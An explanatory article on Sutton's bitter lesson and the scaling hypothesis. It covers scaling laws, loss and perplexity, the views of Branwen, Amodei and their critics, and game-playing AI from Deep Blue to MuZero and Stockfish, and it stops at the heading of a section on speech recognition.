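# The Scaling Hypothesis and the Bitter Lesson: Claims, Evidence and Competing Interpretations

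## What the bitter lesson claims and the terms it rests on

The bitter lesson is the claim that in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation outperform, in the long run, methods that rely on built-in human knowledge of a task. The name comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay he published online in March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that simple learning systems become broadly intelligent when their size, training data and training computation grow enough. Someone can accept that general methods win in the long run but doubt that scale is enough for broad intelligence, as Sutton appears to.

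### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from four observations about seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Then a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

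Search means generating many candidate moves, plans or answers and comparing them. Suppose a chess program finds 30 legal moves in every position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means comparing 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and looking two moves further multiplies that number by 900. A faster computer lets the same program search further ahead without any added knowledge of chess.

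Learning means adjusting a system in the light of data or results. One way to filter spam is to write a list of suspicious words by hand. A learning filter starts with no list and shifts a score for each word as it processes messages that users have marked as spam. More messages and more computing time improve it, while the hand-written list stays as good as its author. In the older vocabulary of AI, as Sutton recalled in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in 2025 as *Richard Sutton*, search and learning were "weak" methods, because they drew no power from human knowledge, and knowledge-laden systems were "strong". (The weak and strong versions of the scaling hypothesis are a different distinction.)

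The essay attributes the pattern to the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend is a generalization of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sutton says that most researchers have nonetheless worked as if the available computation were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

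Recent prices still fit the premise, though unevenly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much performance at the end of a three-year project as at the start, and about 54 times as much after ten years. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over. The estimate also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

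*The Bitter Lesson* can read like a criticism of early AI researchers, but its premise about the cost of computation partly excuses them. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the long dominance of symbolic methods (explicit rules and descriptions that people write) to scarcity. Memory was small, processors were slow and large datasets were impractical to collect, so computers could handle only a drastically simplified picture of the world. On this account, the early researchers chose sensibly for the machines they had, and any mistake they made was in expecting those machines to stay the same.

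The economics do not put knowledge and computation in conflict, and Sutton concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to speed up with general methods.

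The essay's advice to researchers also rests on a second argument, which does not depend on the price of chips. Sutton holds that the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetry, reflect an endlessly complex outside world, so nobody will finish writing them down. He therefore advises researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", meaning procedures for discovering things rather than the discoveries. He has kept to this view. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he imagined an AI whose core design would fill about five pages of code, according to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) in the student newspaper, The Tech.

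### Three kinds of claim

"The Bitter Lesson" mixes a generalization about the past, a prediction and a recommendation. Each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

Historians of the field can check the generalization case by case, and it is the part of the lesson that Sutton now emphasizes. Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems can do research. He suggested that hand-crafting loses today because the supply of human researchers grows much more slowly than computation. If AI researchers multiplied as fast as the chips they run on, crafted solutions might become worth the effort. Sutton doubted that the scenario made sense, but he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", 70 years long, which need not apply to the next 70.

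The prediction is harder to test, because the essay gives no date. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Even if Sutton is right about the eventual outcome, the prediction is little help to a researcher choosing a method for the coming decade. It also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Nielsen expects that trend to slow gradually, and the lesson to apply less as it does, though he guessed that computation per unit cost might still grow another millionfold over a few decades.

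Whether the recommendation holds depends on what the researcher wants. Sutton's second observation is that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a company that has to ship a product in eighteen months may do well to use it, as may a scientist who needs one particular answer. The advice suits people who want lasting progress in AI and can accept losing to a hand-tuned rival for a while. Nielsen concludes that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind, and that mixtures of knowledge and computation often beat either alone. This seems fair, because a past regularity with a plausible cause is a reason to expect more of the same, but doesn't guarantee it for a given problem on a given deadline.

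### What Sutton did not claim

*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine learning, traces the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay's influence and rejects it, arguing that more computation and more data are insufficient by themselves. Sutton rejects it too. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he said that the lesson is all about algorithms and that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. He opposes methods that improve only as people put more into them.

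His career supports this. In July 2026 he left the start-up Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), he considers current deep-learning methods weak and inefficient and thinks they need "fundamentally new ideas". The lab aims to build an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. He would have little reason to attempt this if he thought bigger data centres would suffice.

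The bitter lesson covers only methods that turn extra computation into better results and keep doing so as the amount becomes very large. A chess program that generated billions of positions but never compared them would play no better than before. Whether a given method keeps improving with more computation has to be tested by experiment, and a method may improve over one range and stop improving beyond it.

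Two milder misreadings are also common. One is that prior knowledge is worthless, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it and learning should work together. The other confuses knowing about a domain with specializing in it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difference with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. As computation grows, a system's builders need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

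### Networks, training and compute

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results and an adjustable offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The multipliers and offsets are the network's parameters. A toy network with three inputs, four units in the middle and one output has 16 multipliers and five offsets, or 21 parameters. The largest current networks use the same components in far greater numbers.

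Training sets the network's parameters, which start at random values. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This repeats with the next examples, which for a large language model can total many trillions of pieces of text.

"Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One addition or one multiplication is one FLOP. The toy network needs 32 FLOP to produce an output, not counting the fixed functions. People often confuse FLOP, which is a total, with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. The chips used are chiefly GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts how many FLOP per second a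 dollar buys. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs some tendency to prefer one rule to another before it has any data. This tendency is its inductive bias. The standard example is convolution, a design for image networks that applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture. What the network learns about a cat's ear in the left corner therefore also applies in the right corner, while a network without convolution has to learn this from examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that Yann LeCun, who developed convolution in the 1980s, justified it on the premise that good generalization requires some built-in knowledge of the task.

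Convolution is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Sutton's advice to build in only methods that discover. His essay lists it among the few notions that modern vision networks retain, yet it encodes a human insight about images, and he includes symmetry among the things to leave out. Every learner has some inductive bias, so following the advice can only be a matter of degree. Much of the later debate is about how much structure to build in.

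### Pretraining, loss and reinforcement learning

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, is usually the first and largest stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes pretraining as a simple process that supplies the intelligence, which the field's more varied techniques then harness. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The average penalty is called the loss, or cross-entropy.

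Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the loss, their average, is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss, here 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Greene points out that the loss is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model, so better prediction is also better compression.

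Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. Reinforcement learning predates language models and does not require them. An agent repeatedly senses its situation, acts and receives a reward, and it changes its actions to get more reward. In chess the reward may come only with the win, so the agent also learns a value function, a running estimate of how the game will end. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton gives the example of capturing an opponent's piece. The estimate rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it.

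### A scaling law in numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. The simplest version is a power law in compute:

L(C) = a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line with slope −b. Many fitted versions add a constant for the part of the text that no model could predict.

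Take b = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89, so the loss drops by 11%. If a model with 10²² FLOP has a loss of 2 bits, the formula gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (bits per token) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.00 | |
| 10²³ | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.42 | 0.17 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. If cheaper chips provide 49% more compute per dollar each year, Epoch AI's figure, a fixed budget would need almost six years to buy ten times as much compute, so faster growth has to come from larger budgets.

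The constants hold only for a given way of building and training models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the power law predicts a slightly smaller fall each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that compute began to grow much faster or something else changed, such as the algorithms or the training data.

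A scaling law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. Kaplan notes that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the formula gives no value of L at which a model can prove a theorem or run a business. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that such systems become broadly intelligent as they grow. Its strong and weak versions differ on how many new ideas that growth will still require.

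## Strong and weak versions of the scaling hypothesis

The labels "strong" and "weak" come from Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay published after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. According to the strong version, once researchers have a network design they can enlarge without rethinking it (a scalable architecture), they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen's examples of such designs are convolution and self-attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) relates each word of a text to the others. On this view, nobody has to design the sophisticated behaviour, because it is the easiest way for a large network to do well on many tasks and a large amount of data. Branwen's analogy is the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

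The weak version holds that large amounts of compute are necessary, but that researchers still lack the right algorithms. They will have to find these one at a time, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain from modules for exploration, long-term memory and other functions. Each module improves as it grows, so once someone has a system with the general intelligence of a rat, reaching human level is mostly a matter of making it larger. On this view, compute is valuable because it lets researchers try more algorithms.

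Branwen ascribed the strong version to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, an outsider's inference from what the two companies built and how they spent their money. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has partly confirmed the inference about OpenAI. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders were generally on board with the scaling hypothesis, though many people inside the company were not. The DeepMind label soon went out of date, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) Branwen listed DeepMind among the laboratories prioritizing scale.

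### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Amodei had reached a similar view by 2017. He started in AI in late 2014, working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where he found that making the networks bigger, training them for longer and giving them more data all helped. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), that he first took this for a quirk of speech recognition. After seeing the same pattern in other areas, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he showed to only a few people.

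The hypothesis is that a short list of factors matters a great deal and clever new techniques matter very little. Amodei recalled the list differently in two interviews with Patel. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), he named model size, compute, the quantity and quality of the data, and the loss function, then added symmetries, good numerical conditioning and a last item that he had forgotten. By symmetries he meant that the architecture should fit regularities in the data, as convolution does for images. In *Dario Amodei* (2026), he listed raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, training length, an objective that "can scale to the moon", and two conditions related to numerical stability.

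The 2026 list omits symmetries. They were the only item on the 2023 list that went against Sutton's advice, because using them meant building in something designers knew about the data. Amodei now describes his hypothesis as basically the same as the bitter lesson, which fits the later list better.

New architectures pose a problem for the scaling hypothesis. Patel objected in 2023 that older recurrent networks, however large, would not have produced a model as good as Claude 2. Amodei replied that such networks could not use text far back in the input, and that the Transformer removed this obstacle. On his account, an invention helps by removing something that kept added compute from improving the model. But almost any successful invention can be described this way afterwards, so the hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters named the remaining obstacles in advance.

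### A ladder of claims

"Scaling works" can mean several things, and some need much more evidence than others. The weakest claim is that loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, which is rare outside physics. All three have to grow together, and Amodei told Fridman that they are like the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when one runs out. A larger network that stalls for lack of data therefore does not refute the claim, and neither does a laboratory that runs out of money. A series of sound training runs with enough fresh data would refute it if their losses levelled off well above the fitted curve. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured in 2026 also departs from the earlier trend, but downwards, towards better prediction.

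A stronger claim is that lower loss brings new abilities. Amodei finds these much harder to forecast, and compares the problem to predicting the weather on a particular day when only the averages are known. Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly, but the model may have been improving gradually before they appeared. In addition, for example, the probability it gave to the right answer may have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand long before anyone saw a correct sum. The claim would fail if loss kept falling over a long series of models but fair tests showed no progress on tasks the early models could not do.

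A less drastic finding is that models with the same loss can differ in ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The gains presumably came mainly from post-training, the stages of training after pretraining. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Treating it as one measure among several seems about right if a model can improve this much while its perplexity stays the same.

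The strongest claim is that scaling known methods is enough to reach human-level intelligence. Believers in the weak hypothesis can accept the earlier claims without accepting this one. No experiment could refute the claim as stated, because a supporter can always blame a failure on too little compute or count the next invention as a known method. It would become testable if both sides agreed on a list of methods and a maximum amount of compute. The claim would then fail if some human ability stayed out of reach up to that maximum, and the evidence against it would be stronger if a new algorithm supplied the ability at no greater scale.

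In 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to the possibility that AI would fall short on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that AI would succeed at such tasks, because he already saw skills carry over to them from tasks with checkable answers.

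### Why predicting text might require understanding

Supporters need a reason to think that a falling loss leads to intelligence and not just better autocomplete. They usually argue that people's writing depends on what they know and how they reason, so a system that predicts it well enough has to reproduce both. Branwen describes the stages a model goes through as its loss per character falls, using rough figures based on watching small networks that predict text one character at a time.

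| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What its text is like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random symbols |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | Gibberish made of letters |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other | Nonsense with a recognizable topic |
| About 2 | How words combine, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" | Sentences that begin to make sense |
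| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, genres | Human-sounding for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What people know when they do the same task | Indistinguishable from a person's |

The top figure comes from how computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, and a random guesser gives each a probability of 1/256, for a loss of 8 bits. At 0.7 bits, a person is in effect choosing among 1.6 equally likely characters. The 0.7-bit figure is uncertain. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character by asking people to guess upcoming characters.

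Early progress is large and easy because letter frequencies help predict every character. Later gains are smaller. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model with no grasp of gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so always predicting the pronoun correctly would lower the average loss by about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice if a story described a character as alive and ten sentences later as dead, but Branwen estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

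This is why a model should learn to reason during the last fractions of a bit of loss reduction. In the 2022 essay, Branwen explains that a model will memorize an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts reduce the loss a lot and reasoning rarely helps predict the next word. Once the model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, much of its remaining error is in passages that depend on logic, causes or people's motives. Amodei gave Patel an example from child psychology. Mary leaves an object in a room, and Chuck removes it while she isn't looking. To predict how a story continues after "Mary thinks", a model has to keep track of her false belief about where the object is.

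Memorization is at first easier than learning a general procedure. Branwen estimates that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, so the procedure eventually becomes the more compact way to predict them. The same should be true of other skills, provided that the data are varied enough that shortcuts would take up more space than a general procedure, and the network is large enough to hold that procedure.

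### Whether the last bits are within reach

Branwen called this argument "logically impeccable" but was not convinced by it until GPT-3 succeeded. To Branwen, it had resembled a magic trick. Theorists already had algorithms that solve AI on paper but need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might be similarly impractical, requiring more text than exists or networks a hundred orders of magnitude larger. Models might also never get past absorbing surface facts, or might need a completely different architecture to handle abstraction.

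Even so, Branwen guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and extended the scaling curve to estimate that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute, at a cost in 2020 of around $10 trillion. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it depends heavily on a figure for human loss that nobody had measured on the same text.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted most of the argument, including that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist objected that these claims don't establish how much compute a noticeable gain in intelligence takes. The argument would be urgent if the gain took ten times as much compute, but irrelevant if it took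 a hundred tenfold increases. The abilities that matter might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small for researchers to distinguish from sampling noise.

The enthusiasts' evidence against this was that GPT-3 was smarter than its predecessor, GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had shown it. Larger models do better on a written prompt partly because they are better at guessing what the tester wants. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. From years of reading samples, nostalgebraist had the impression that larger models wrote sensibly for longer but then failed just as badly.

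That impression may be accurate and still understate the gain. In the comments under nostalgebraist's essay, a researcher called janus gave the example of a task that takes 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A steady decline in small errors can therefore make a useless system dependable over a fairly short range of scale.

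The essay also made a forecast, and the important part of it failed. It predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine language work without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, with notes that already softened some claims. In one note, nostalgebraist acknowledged early results from a large set of test tasks, some of which models suddenly began to manage at around 100 billion parameters.

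The forecast was right about large practical effects but wrong that little would come of the models' reasoning. Models now produce groundbreaking mathematics, and they began to do so at an attainable loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures for log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation data: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that first achieved such results, a fall of less than a quarter. A defender of the forecast could argue that reinforcement learning and other post-training also contributed. A narrower claim about pretraining alone could then still hold, but the original prediction about reasoning would not.

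### Low loss with wrong answers

Even a model with very low loss can give wrong answers, because loss is an average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying a string of bits. Suppose a Transformer correctly copies a long string of zeros with near certainty. If the string is long enough, changing its last bit to a 1 makes so little difference inside the network that the model still outputs all zeros. Only the wrong last bit incurs a large penalty, so the average penalty approaches zero as the string gets longer, and so does the pressure from training to correct the mistake.

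The proof covers Transformers with the usual ways of encoding position, and this version assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol. A small network trained on copying behaved as predicted, and so did Google's Gemma 3 4B, though less cleanly.

Choosing the model with the lower loss can also mean choosing the less accurate one, because confident mistakes increase loss so much. By the formula that Veličković and colleagues use, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.91 bits. A second model answers with 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but each mistake adds 6.6 bits, so its average loss is 1.34 bits. It would need to be right about 86% of the time to match the first model's loss.

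How reliably lower loss goes with higher accuracy depends on how familiar the inputs are. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was 0.31, so lower loss was weakly associated with worse accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses.

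The ideal predictor in Branwen's argument would still get the changed bit right, but this evidence weakens the inference from a low average loss to sound reasoning in an actual model. If reasoning accounts for only hundredths of a bit, failures of reasoning barely change the average. The test with longer strings also suggests that the problem is worst on unfamiliar inputs, where reasoning is most needed.

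Amodei raised a related concern in 2023, when he told Patel that if scaling stalled, he would suspect the loss function. He reasoned that in advanced programming a few rare tokens matter far more than the rest, and their signal could be lost in the noise. He would then turn to reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole answer for being right. Three years later he told Patel that Anthropic was seeing reinforcement learning scale the same way as pretraining, on mathematics contests and many other tasks. Supporters of the strong hypothesis can fairly call this a known method used on a larger scale, but they can no longer cite it as evidence that predicting text is enough.

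## How search and learning overtook hand-built knowledge in games, speech, translation and vision

Most of the evidence for the bitter lesson comes from fields older than language models. Sutton gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision a paragraph each, with hardly any numbers. The technical record supports his general account in all four fields, and in machine translation too. But the winning systems contained more human knowledge than he mentions, and some still do.

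### Deep Blue

A traditional chess program searches through lines of play and uses an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each one. Programmers can put expert judgement into this function, such as by awarding points for a sheltered king. They found early on that this was slow, and mostly gave up quality of knowledge for speed. For decades the usual evaluation function added up a few features that were easy to compute.

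IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search". The machine had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one early goal of the project was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster.

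By 1997 speed was no longer the priority. The chip's designers set out to include every evaluation term in the chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room to correct weaknesses found later. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu wrote in 2002 that the evaluation recognized about 8,000 patterns, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 machine, which had lost to Kasparov. Grandmasters helped prepare the openings. The 1997 machine was also faster, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from chess knowledge.

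Sutton is right that search worked better than trying to make programs consider only a few moves, as people do. But Deep Blue is poor evidence for *general* methods. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, points out that earlier superhuman chess programs were so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to another problem would take significant human effort.

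### TD-Gammon

Deep search helps little in backgammon because each turn has about 400 continuations (21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each), against 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions well. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first tried to teach this judgement with Neurogammon, a neural network that learned from expert games. Its inputs were the raw board and a few handcrafted features encoding experts' concepts. Neurogammon won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

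His next program learned by playing against itself (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). Its moves were random at first, and early games could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60. The network estimated the outcome at every turn. Training moved each estimate a little towards the next one, because later estimates are usually based on more information, and moved the last estimate towards the actual result. Each correction also applied to the estimates for earlier positions, but it shrank by a constant factor with each turn back. If that factor were 0.7, the estimate from three turns earlier would get 0.7³ of the correction, or about a third.

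A network with 40 units in its middle layer, given only the raw board as input, reached Neurogammon's level after 200,000 games. Larger networks and more games had improved play substantially. The network started with no knowledge of strategy, but its input weights formed patterns that resembled features an expert might have chosen. This result supports Sutton's claim well, since self-play made up for the lack of both expert games and handcrafted features.

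In the early 1990s, learning with expert features still worked better than learning alone. The knowledge-free version of TD-Gammon was only a strong intermediate player. The version that became famous used Neurogammon's handcrafted features, and Tesauro took its rule for doubling the stakes from a 1970s formula. Version 1.0 lost to leading human players by about 0.25 points a game over 51 games. Version 2.0, with much more training and a shallow search, lost by 0.18 points a game over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

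### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go has far more legal moves than chess and no measure of who is ahead as simple as counting pieces, and programs played it badly for decades. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. One of its neural networks had learned to predict experts' moves from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself, while another estimated who would win. A search used the first network to choose which moves to examine, and the second, together with quick simulated games, to judge the resulting positions.

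In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes the stones on the board and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. The search then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. It favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, and moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. The more simulations pass through a move, the higher its new probability, π. These new probabilities usually select much stronger moves than p does. Once the game has ended with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

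(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the winner, and the second penalizes a network whose choice of moves differs from the search's. (A third term, omitted here, discourages very large parameters.) A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 75%.

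| Program | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | Not given | 3,055 |

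The 100–0 score is a poor measure of the value of the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that using a residual network, whose shortcuts around groups of layers make very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Master is a better comparison, because it used the same basic algorithm and architecture as Zero but added human games and hand-designed features. The team also trained a copy of Zero's architecture on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

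The newer versions of AlphaGo needed much less hardware to play. DeepMind (2017) credits better chips and, more recently, better algorithms. This is consistent with Sutton's call for algorithms that make good use of computation, but it shows that the bigger computer doesn't always win. Much of the computation had also moved from play to training. If a game lasts 200 moves, Zero's 4.9 million training games, at 1,600 simulations a move, come to about 1.6 trillion simulations. Zero still relied heavily on search during play, and its rating fell by more than 2,000 points without it.

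AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), using 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games. In 100 games against Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game rematch that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

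DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searched without being given the rules. Its predecessors had looked ahead with a perfect simulator of the game, while MuZero learned a model that predicts only what planning needs: the reward, the value of a position and the likely next move. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new standard on 57 Atari video games. MuZero was still given the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game. But the sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero is probably the best single case for the bitter lesson, because at each step the designers removed knowledge and the program got no weaker.

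### Stockfish keeps its search and replaces its judgement

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand and developers had tuned over many test games. In August 2020 the developers added NNUE, a small neural network that works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which the new version took 63% of the points, a gain of 93 Elo. It did so while examining only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

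The gap then widened. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, compares the first official release with the network to the release before it. By August 2023, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, and the developers deleted it, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A player rated 250 points below an opponent should score about 19% against them. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which hand-built knowledge levels off and a learned replacement keeps improving.

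Still, a great deal of human design survived. Stockfish searches with alpha-beta, a method that skips lines which cannot affect the choice of move, and programmers have spent decades refining its rules for what else to skip. The network is also designed around the fact that a typical chess move changes the place of only one or two pieces, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation and run quickly on an ordinary processor. The hand-built evaluation also helped train the networks that replaced it. The first networks learned from the scores that moderately deep searches, using that evaluation, had given to millions of positions.

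### Speech recognition

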